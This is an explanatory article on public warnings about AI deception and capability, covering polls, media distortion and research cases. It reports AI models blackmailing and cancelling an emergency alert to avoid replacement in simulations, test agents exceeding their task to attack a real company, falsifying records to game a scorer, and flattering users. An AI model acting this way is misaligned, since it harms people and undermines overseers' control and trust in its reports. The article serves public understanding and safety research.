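# Whether and how to warn the public about AI deception and the growing power of AI systems

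## What the public is warned about and what it already believes

A public warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is any message that tells the general public about a danger of AI, whether in an open letter, a book, an advertisement or the small print under a chatbot's text box. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and the heads of AI companies have issued many such warnings, often saying that AI systems can deceive people or that they are quickly becoming more capable. Some researchers fear that these growing capabilities pose an existential risk, meaning that AI could cause human extinction or permanently take control away from humanity. People who study the issue disagree about whether the public needs such warnings and what form they should take.

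### What counts as AI deception

Most of the systems in question are large language models. They learn to produce text by predicting the next word, and companies then train them further to be helpful in conversation. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" as a means to some end other than telling the truth. The behavior must follow a regular pattern that tends to leave people with false beliefs, so a one-off mistake doesn't count. The pattern must also come from training that rewarded something besides accuracy, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating human text. Nobody can yet settle whether these systems have beliefs or intentions, so Park and colleagues deliberately leave that question open and ask only whether we would call the behavior deceptive in a human.

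*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) also defines deception without reference to mental states, but does so by the effect on the listener. It counts a statement as deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. This covers true statements that mislead, such as a carmaker's boast about a safety award that omits a rival's award from a more credible body. It also seems to cover plain mistakes, since they can lead people astray too. A regulator might welcome such a broad definition, but it is a drawback for someone writing a warning, because "AI deception" can mean at least four different things that call for different responses.

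When a chatbot invents a scandal about a real person, researchers call this error hallucination or confabulation. Park and colleagues exclude it from their definition of deception because the falsehood serves no goal.

**Sycophancy** is the tendency of an AI system to agree with its user and flatter them even when the user is wrong. It meets the definition of deception because the user's false belief comes from the system's regular tendency to please.

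**Persuasion on someone's instructions.** A scammer can have a model write phishing emails, and a political campaign can have one write a separate message to every voter. In these cases a person chooses the aim, existing law can often hold that person responsible, and the text may be true. But the boundary of this category is blurry because, as Tarsney notes, the campaign's messages might contain falsehoods that nobody on its staff knew about or intended.

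**Strategic deception by the system itself** occurs when a system misleads someone because doing so helps it complete a task, although no one told it to. Park and colleagues' longest example is CICERO, which Meta built to play the alliance-making board game Diplomacy and tried to train to be honest.

Users can catch a chatbot's errors by looking things up, but they have less reason to look when the chatbot has just told them they are right. One danger Park and colleagues list is that a system may behave well during safety tests in order to pass them, and ordinary users can do nothing about this except press for better rules.

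### What "growing power" means

Warnings about the growing power of AI concern two developments that outsiders can observe. AI systems are completing longer tasks unaided, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. Companies are also giving these systems access to computers, so that an "agent" can run programs, open websites and send messages as well as reply in a chat window.

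Warnings about AI deception and warnings about the growing power of AI systems overlap. An agent can act on its own error, whereas a chatbot's error misinforms one reader, who may or may not act on it. Tarsney cites the worry that a persuasive enough system might talk people into connecting it to the internet or copying its code elsewhere, or out of shutting it down at a crucial moment.

The speed of the change is hard to convey. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which people underestimate exponential growth, including educated people who know about the bias. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, and the paper openly argues for mobilizing the public on AI risk, which may have influenced its conclusions about strategy.

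### What a warning is for

People who issue warnings about AI want to change what the public believes about it, what policies governments and companies adopt, or how people use AI tools. Success at one is easy to mistake for success at another. People can evidently have a low opinion of AI and still use it. In October 2026, 57% of Americans told the polling firm Ipsos that AI was bad for society, yet 50% said that it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

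For each aim, people have to see the warning, understand it and believe it. If the aim is policy or safer use, they also have to act on it. Some people drop out at every step. For policy, acting means voting on the issue, writing to a legislator or joining a campaign, and officials then have to respond. For safer use, the action takes a few seconds at a keyboard, but success is harder to define. The target is appropriate reliance, which means following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A warning can reduce overreliance, which is following wrong advice, and still miss this target if it leads users to ignore good advice as well.

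Opinion polls mostly measure what people believe about AI and reveal very little about what they do. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from studies between 2014 and 2023 for *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, their review for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The vast majority of the questions were about what people know or judge to be true. The researchers caution that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into behavior.

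### Warnings since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, spoke about deception in particular that year. In a CNN interview that Park and colleagues quote, he said that an AI much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation because it would have learned this from people.

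The CAIS statement is unusual because the public's response to it was measured. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports two surveys. In the first, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The second asked people for their reasons. The most common objection, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other things mattered more, often climate change. Among the same group, 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought that AI was not a threat yet. The statement may have prompted the objection about priorities by naming nuclear war and pandemics, since many respondents objected to that comparison.

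In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that would surpass people at essentially all mental work) until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Much of the warning in 2026 came from inside the industry. Employees published a letter in July, and on September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators within the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation.

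President Donald Trump opposed slowing AI development, arguing that it would give China an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Pulse of NH reported that he has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", though he met several technology executives in September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

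Internet searches suggest that the 2023 warnings about AI did not stir the public into action. Trippenbach and colleagues found that "AI extinction" remained an extremely rare search term despite the pause letter and the CAIS statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press ran stories about suicides in which chatbots had played a part. Searches are a rough measure of whether the warnings got through, since a person who reads a headline and believes it has no need to look it up.

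### How worried Americans are

More Americans are negative than positive about AI, however pollsters ask the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found this by comparing five surveys from 2026, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up to answer. The table below shows the autumn results beside Pew Research Center's June figure.

| Pollster and date (2026) | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle or no opinion | Positive |
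|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, September | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 53% | 13% | 34% |
| AP-NORC, published in October | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Ipsos, October | Bad or good for society | 57% | – | 42% |

The share of AI enthusiasts looks tiny in Pew's survey and substantial in Ipsos's, largely because Pew offers a middle answer that many people choose.

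Pew has the longest series. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of U.S. adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 (38%) and 2023 (52%). The pause letter, the extinction statement and the first months of ChatGPT all fell in that period, so the series can't be used to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. The national figure barely moved over the next three years, though the warnings continued. But in that time concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

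Large majorities already agree with the people issuing warnings about AI policy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, so many people already distinguish misuse from a system acting by itself. The same poll found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust could weaken warnings from chief executives, although people may well believe a manufacturer they distrust when he says his own product is dangerous.

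The gap between the parties depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI "very serious", against 29% of Republicans. On Pew's question the gap is smaller, 56% against 49%.

Question wording affects poll results most when the stakes are highest, as with human extinction. In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. In October, Ipsos asked people to rate the risk of several possible consequences of AI, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The results could differ this much without anyone changing their mind, because a person who feels uneasy about a remote possibility counts toward Quinnipiac's 73% but not Ipsos's 33%. The 38% who told Quinnipiac they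 were "very concerned" are much closer to the Ipsos result. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, but Quinnipiac asked only how concerned they were. A campaigner could quote either number honestly, but the two would give an audience very different impressions.

### How little it weighs against other problems

Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, and it can stay low while concern is high. Jamie E and David_Moss (2025) report in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* that 37% of about 5,600 American adults surveyed in early 2025 worried about AI "only a little bit" and another 19% not at all. That June the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland), and AI ranked below war, climate change,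 mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that this matters for policy because elites and institutions largely decide what happens to an issue the public does not rank highly, whatever preferences people express in polls.

Both surveys predate the warnings of 2026, but pollsters asked again before the November 3 midterm elections. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that half of Americans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy in the first days of October. About as many were very concerned about the difficulty of finding work (48%), and far more about the price of gas and energy (74%) or of food and consumer goods (73%). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that voters polled by Gallup gave priority to the economy, healthcare and the war with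 Iran. An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

The hardest test is a question with no list of answers. When Pew asked voters this way what they most wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about, 29% named the economy. Ethics in government came second with 9%, the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena reported in *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, so no more than 9% can have named AI.

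Some evidence points the other way. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI "harming the political process" ranked third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh in Chapman University's spring 2026 survey of American fears, the first time AI had reached the top ten. Emerson's September poll, also reported by Kauno diena, found that AI regulation was among the leading factors in voters' decisions. The Chapman result is good evidence that AI has risen among Americans' fears, because the university repeats the survey every year. But the survey measures how frightening people find each item, and people can fear something without basing their vote on it.

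AI's distance from daily life may be part of the explanation. 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year before. AI did enter the midterm campaigns in one concrete form, the data centers that run it. EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72% of people opposed having one in their own community.

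## Turning research findings into accurate public claims

Most people hear about AI deception from a headline, a video or a friend, several steps removed from the research. Each retelling leaves out more, and the details of how the experiment worked are usually lost first.

In a famous example from 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (the safety report published with a new model) described how the model had tried to hire a worker through the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model claimed to be a blind person who needed help. The New York Times later retold the story in an article titled "How Could AI Destroy Humanity". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out two facts that retellings rarely mention. A researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser, because the model could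 not browse the web. The prompts and the transcript are also not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher encouraged the lie too.

Five questions catch most omissions of this kind:

- Did it happen in a test or in real use? A test can show that a system is able to do something, but it is a poor guide to how often the system does it elsewhere.
- Did anyone prompt the behavior? Researchers can tell a model to lie, tell it to win at all costs, or simply leave it no honest way to succeed.
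- How often did it happen, and out of how many attempts?
- Which model did it, and do people still use that model?
- Who checked the result, and what could they see?

### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for its new model, Claude Opus 4, that described a test involving a fictional company. According to an extract quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, the researchers gave the model access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" in its first report.

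The following month Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

Both sides tend to understate how hard it is to say whether the researchers prompted this behavior. Nobody asked the models to blackmail anyone. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, notes that an earlier experiment had told models that nothing mattered except their goal, whereas Anthropic gave them a mild aim, such as promoting American industry, or no explicit aim. Anthropic also ran control versions without the threat of replacement, and no model attempted blackmail in those, so the blackmail depended on the threat.

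But the researchers had also closed off the alternatives. In some versions, emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind. Anthropic said openly that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". Summerfield and colleagues point out that Anthropic also acknowledged, in its supplementary material, that the story put strong pressure on the model. An accurate account needs to mention both the missing instruction and the missing alternatives.

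The 96% is how often a model resorted to blackmail in repeated runs of one invented situation. A headline that gives the number without the setting can lead readers to mistake it for the chance that a chatbot will blackmail its user. Sometimes a summary leaves out only part of the setting. OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has an AI-written summary that mentions "research experiments" but also says that models "issued blackmail threats against engineers". A reader could easily conclude that real engineers received them.

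The claim that "Claude blackmails people to avoid shutdown" is now out of date as well as misleading. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. However, Anthropic is reporting on its own product, using a test it set out to pass. Salib notes that the 2025 models misbehaved less when they suspected a scenario was fake, so newer models may get a perfect score partly because they recognize this famous one. In a 2026 follow-up on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records and hid a code change. The evidence supports saying that Anthropic fixed the blackmail in this test, but not that it fixed deception.

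A fair public version could be as short as this: "In a 2025 experiment with a fictional company, an AI model nearly always tried blackmail when researchers left it no other way to avoid replacement. Its developer says newer versions no longer do this in the same test."

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz made a YouTube video about the same study for Species, his AI safety channel with more than 300,000 subscribers. He told other creators at an event in Berkeley that the video, which was about the blackmail test, had flopped at first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This is Spartz's own account of a single video, and YouTube's recommendations may have changed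 for other reasons, but it gives other creators a memorable story about what works.

The video's list of references still carries the old title, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*. In Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, a streamer plays the video and reacts to it. He opens with the new claim, that an AI "literally" attempted murder to avoid shutdown.

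The claim has a real basis in a separate scenario, where Anthropic put the models in charge of a company's emergency alerts. The executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a server room running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. Salib reports that the models canceled it about 60% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4 did so in 65% of simulations and DeepSeek-R1 in 94%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Anthropic called the setup "extremely contrived", as Nolan notes, and did not think anyone would deploy current models this way.

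The table below compares the two titles and some of the narration with these accounts of the study. The wording of the titles and narration comes from the copy in Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025).

| Claim | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|
| An AI blackmailed "a researcher" (old title) | The target was a fictional employee of a fictional company |
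| An AI "literally" attempted murder (new title and narration) | Most models canceled an emergency alert in a simulation, and no real person was in danger |
| "No one told it to do this" | Correct, since no prompt asked for blackmail |
| "The prompts were totally neutral" | Anthropic deliberately limited the options to failure or harm |
| Claude and Gemini chose blackmail "over 95% of the time" | Correct for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in that scenario |

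Others besides Spartz use the word "murder". Salib, a law professor, does, and Anthropic's 2026 follow-up describes its earlier scenarios as involving "blackmail, corporate espionage, and murder". The problem with Spartz's line is that it says "literally" and leaves out the word "simulation". The source list cites a Newsweek article for that line, although it cites Anthropic's appendix for the rates at which models left the executive to die.

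The narration explains that researchers set up a scenario, and it ends by mentioning a "safe and controlled setting". Citing Anthropic's appendix, it also reports that explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Viewers who stay to the end learn much of the context, but many more people will have seen only the title. "In a simulation, most AI models let a man die to avoid being replaced" would have been accurate and still alarming, though nobody knows how many views it would have drawn.

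Some critics worry more generally about words that make software sound human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words change readers' opinions. Most of the 815 people in their final US sample read several pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions used human terms, such as "how they think", and others used neutral ones, such as "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on losing control of AI, job losses or safety testing. A separate group of 97 read articles that explicitly warned of catastrophe, and their views shifted substantially.

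This suggests that, in a warning, describing the danger accurately matters more than removing every "thinks" and "knows". However, the experiment tested only mild wording in a single sitting. The result doesn't justify using "murder", which is a claim about what happened as well as a human term.

### The Hugging Face incident

The blackmail and the murder took place in stories that researchers wrote, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and each agent was supposed to work alone on an assigned target. Instead, many agents found a way to communicate and together carried out an attack that lasted several days.

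OpenAI published its own technical report and let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

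The incident was partly a test and partly real, because the agents were being tested but their victim, Hugging Face, was not part of the test. The agents were also only partly following instructions. OpenAI had told them to hack something, so the hacking itself was no surprise, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Agents joined in even though they recognized in their written reasoning that this was outside their task. Many had been given impossible tasks by accident, so they had no legitimate way to succeed. The model in the blackmail test was in the same position, but there it was planned.

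The share of agents that attacked depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the total, but they were the vast majority of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack. A company could truthfully use the first figure and a campaigner the second, so it is safer to give the number of attackers and say where it comes from.

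Even a simple count can change when research findings are reported. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that "thousands" of agents had collaborated on a secret message board, which is more than the investigators found. The same sentence correctly gave the number of messages as more than 70,000.

A retelling can also misstate the motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, so "AI agents tried to break free" would be a poor summary. The incident is also less direct evidence of deception than it sounds. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But the agents were trying to fool the scoring software into giving them a passing score. That is a serious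 problem for anyone who relies on such records, though it differs from a chatbot misleading its user.

The outside check was much stronger than usual, but it had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyze that many, and they describe the agents' analysis as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

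They also did not try to explain what in the models' training had produced the behavior. METR argues in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that investigators would need to rerun all the models involved, interview staff and search the training data to find out. Until someone does this, people warning the public can describe what the agents did but should be careful about explaining why.

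For example, the evidence supports saying, "In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked a real company without being told to."

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

Neither of these cases involved a member of the public using a chatbot. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users quickly complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had paid too much attention to short-term user feedback when training the model.

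The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 showed sycophancy in real use, without a constructed scenario. OpenAI confirmed the problem itself, which is good evidence because the company had reason to play it down. The evidence is weaker on frequency. Much of what was public was screenshots that users had picked because they were striking, and these can't show how often the average person received bad advice. An accurate warning would be far less exciting than one about blackmail, but it would describe something that happened to ordinary users: "In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it was too eager to please."

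### What critics say about research on scheming

Researchers say an AI system is "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that much of the research on scheming repeats mistakes from an earlier field.

In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams taught apes to sign and reported remarkable successes. A chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results with his own chimpanzee, Nim. But when he recorded every interaction and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously cueing Nim. One of Nim's longer sequences was 16 signs begging for an orange. The field lost its funding after Terrace published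 his findings.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in scheming research. They object that it relies on striking anecdotes, such as the TaskRabbit story, without estimating how often the behavior occurs. They also find that many studies lack a proper comparison. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers and it did, which may only show that models follow instructions. In another, researchers counted an AI's unexpected chess moves as possible attempts to cheat, when some may simply have been bad moves.

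Their third complaint is that the field has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. Suppose a model receives conflicting instructions to finish a task and to shut down, and it wavers between them. An experiment in which the instructions conflicted about which of two desserts to recommend would have the same structure, but it wouldn't sound sinister or make anyone worry about human extinction. Finally, they object to language that attributes beliefs and desires to a model without good evidence. They compare the model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one.

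"Lessons from a Chimp" does not claim that scheming is impossible, and it calls for better methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously. It also concedes that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, since chimpanzees were not becoming more capable every few months.

Some of these criticisms don't apply to the Hugging Face incident. No researcher scripted it, the victim was real, and the investigators counted how many agents took part. The incident also weakens Summerfield and colleagues' reassurance that people can simply tell a fully compliant model what to do, because agents joined the attack after recognizing in writing that it was out of scope. Anthropic's control versions of the blackmail test partly address the complaint about missing comparisons, although that study appeared shortly before the critique.

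Other objections still stand. The agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them, so the incident does not show that they had lasting goals of their own. Summerfield and colleagues already accepted that AI systems often find unwanted ways to score well. The investigators also relied on the agents' written reasoning to explain the agents' behavior, and such text may not faithfully reflect how a model reaches its decisions.

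Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail gives the critics some support. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If that is right, the model was playing a familiar villain, much as the comparison with an actor suggests. But unlike an actor, a model may have access to a company's email, and a person who receives a blackmail threat from it has little reason to care whether the model meant it.

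Public claims should describe what AI systems do, not what they might want or feel. For example, there is good evidence for saying "The agents attacked a company they had no permission to attack," but not for saying "The agents wanted to be free."

### Putting a time horizon into plain words

Warnings about the growing power of AI often rely on a single number, METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures how long skilled people take to complete the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from the time people need for it. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

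METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a result of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

The hours in METR's results measure how long a task would take a person, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The most tempting mistake is to say that a 16-hour result means the AI can work alone for 16 hours. SuanNi made this mistake in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, writing that the strongest agents "ran for more than two full workdays" in METR's tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects this reading in its FAQ.

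It also warns against concluding that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could replace a worker for a day. The test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and messier goals. The human completion times come from skilled people who were new to the project, so an experienced employee might need much less time for the same work.

Even "half the time" needs some care, because it doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

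The interval for METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" starts at 8.5 hours, so the phrase wrongly suggests a guaranteed minimum. METR explains that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A plain sentence should therefore give the range: "In March 2026, testers estimated that an Anthropic model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person around two working days, though the true figure could be anywhere from one to seven." A shorter version could drop the range but should keep "about half the time" and "software tasks", because the claim would change without them.

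A warning also shouldn't present the Mythos result as the current limit of what AI can do, because companies have released stronger models since March. As of early September 2026, METR had not added any newer model to its chart. It had published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust.

Showing growth requires at least two measurements from the same version of the test. The figure for GPT-5 above comes from METR's older set of tasks, so comparing it with the Mythos figure would exaggerate the change. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 announcement, put GPT-5 at 214 minutes on the current set, but a correction in March lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. A campaigner could fairly say that the length of software task an AI completes half the time rose from about three hours for a model released in August 2025 to roughly two working days for one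 tested the following March.

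## Deciding whether a public warning is justified

An accurate claim about AI can still be a poor choice for a public warning. The people who hear it may be unable to act on it, or the public may become less willing to trust a later warning. Whether a warning is worth these drawbacks depends largely on the danger it describes.

### Reasons to warn

In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, objects that companies are reshaping society without anyone's consent, using systems that experts say could kill everybody. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also appeals to fairness, because AI will reach everyone while the companies and investors involved are shaping the rules. At its strongest, Sherman's argument doesn't require the warning to do any good. A surgeon has to tell a patient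 about the risks of an operation even if the patient will almost certainly go ahead, and people exposed to a risk from AI have a similar claim to hear about it. But the patient should also hear how likely a complication is and whether other surgeons disagree, so a right to know supports only warnings about AI that include the doubts.

The democratic argument for warning the public depends on whether public pressure changes policy. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that governments respond to issues the public ranks highly. They point to campaigns on civil rights, climate and gun rights that put their causes on the political agenda, and to research crediting nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. This evidence shows that campaigns can work, but not how often they do, because it doesn't count the ones that failed. The Machine Intelligence Research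 Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI (2024) reasons that elected officials want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more of the public calls for it. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the publication Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever constituencies organize will shape the law.

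Other warnings are meant to help people protect themselves. In *Why We Need a 'Truth Campaign' for the AI Era*, Laroia and Slaiman (2026), both former advisers to the leadership of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, note that companies have marketed chatbots as oracles and friends and have little financial reason to tell users to be skeptical. They want users to know that chatbots predict text, sometimes make things up and are poor at checking facts, and that companies may train future models on what people tell them. States could pay for this education with money from lawsuits against technology companies. The case for such warnings is strong for errors, sycophancy and scams, because a person can check an answer or hang up on a cloned voice, but much weaker for strategic deception by the system itself.

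The last argument is that policy and technical preparations take years, while a frightened legislature may act within weeks and use whatever proposal is at hand. In a strategy update published earlier in 2024, MIRI says that policy work may be worth doing even if governments refuse to halt AI training now, because officials could build on it if a major disaster short of extinction later alarmed the public. MIRI also asks for an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field if governments decide they need to.

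### Reasons to hold back

Experts dispute the most severe claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for the idea that humanity is in imminent danger, and think the forecasts overestimate current technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world. The newspaper doesn't cite a survey, and an expert who rejects the word "imminent" could still take a longer-term risk seriously. The economist Tyler Cowen has a more general objection to arguments for existential risk: "No one can foresee those futures!" The blogger Scott Alexander quotes him in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* and replies that uncertainty about the future is no reason to assume it will be fine. Alexander is right, but a campaigner can't use his reply to decide what probability to put in an advertisement. The dispute has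 little bearing on more modest claims, such as the claim that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

A second objection is that most people can do very little to change how AI develops, as Transformer's article admits. Sherman answers that a campaign should focus on "persuading people that they can make a difference". The article adds that customers, workers, investors and voters have more leverage over large companies than researchers do. This reply works only if the warning gives people something to do. Otherwise, telling them that AI might kill them could frighten them without making them any safer.

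Briefing officials may work better than addressing the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that a three-person team at ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. That is a lot for three people to achieve, though public backing is still far from a law. Some people inside MIRI also have doubts about appealing to the public. In a dissent added to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, expected more from giving technical research to government scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies than from public communication built on philosophical arguments.

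The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a badly run popular movement could ruin the AI safety community's best assets, which he says are its expert credibility and the vague support most people already have for regulation. He also worries that a movement would take up so many causes, from data centers to child safety, that the resulting laws would leave out existential risk. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little that unites Hollywood writers on strike, towns that oppose data centers and researchers who write about superintelligence.

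MIRI replies that targeting officials alone is expensive and probably not enough, because some lack the background to judge the arguments and legislators tend to weaken strong proposals as they bargain. McCoy answers that a cause without organized constituencies can't match the industry's money. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Briefing officials and warning the public can also support each other, since a briefed legislator is more likely to act when voters are asking about the same issue. The two approaches mainly compete for staff and money, though a clumsy public message could also reduce officials' trust in the people who brief them.

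The fourth objection is that false alarms reduce credibility. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears that too many early warnings will stop people from listening when artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as a person) does arrive. On the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, the author replies that a good lookout should raise many false alarms. If losing the flock to a wolf is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, then saving the flock is worth up to 99 false alarms. She suggests keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them instead of mocking every warning that doesn't come true.

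Alexander gives a related example in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. A doctor warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor can still sensibly warn against a higher dose, because the safe limit remains unknown.

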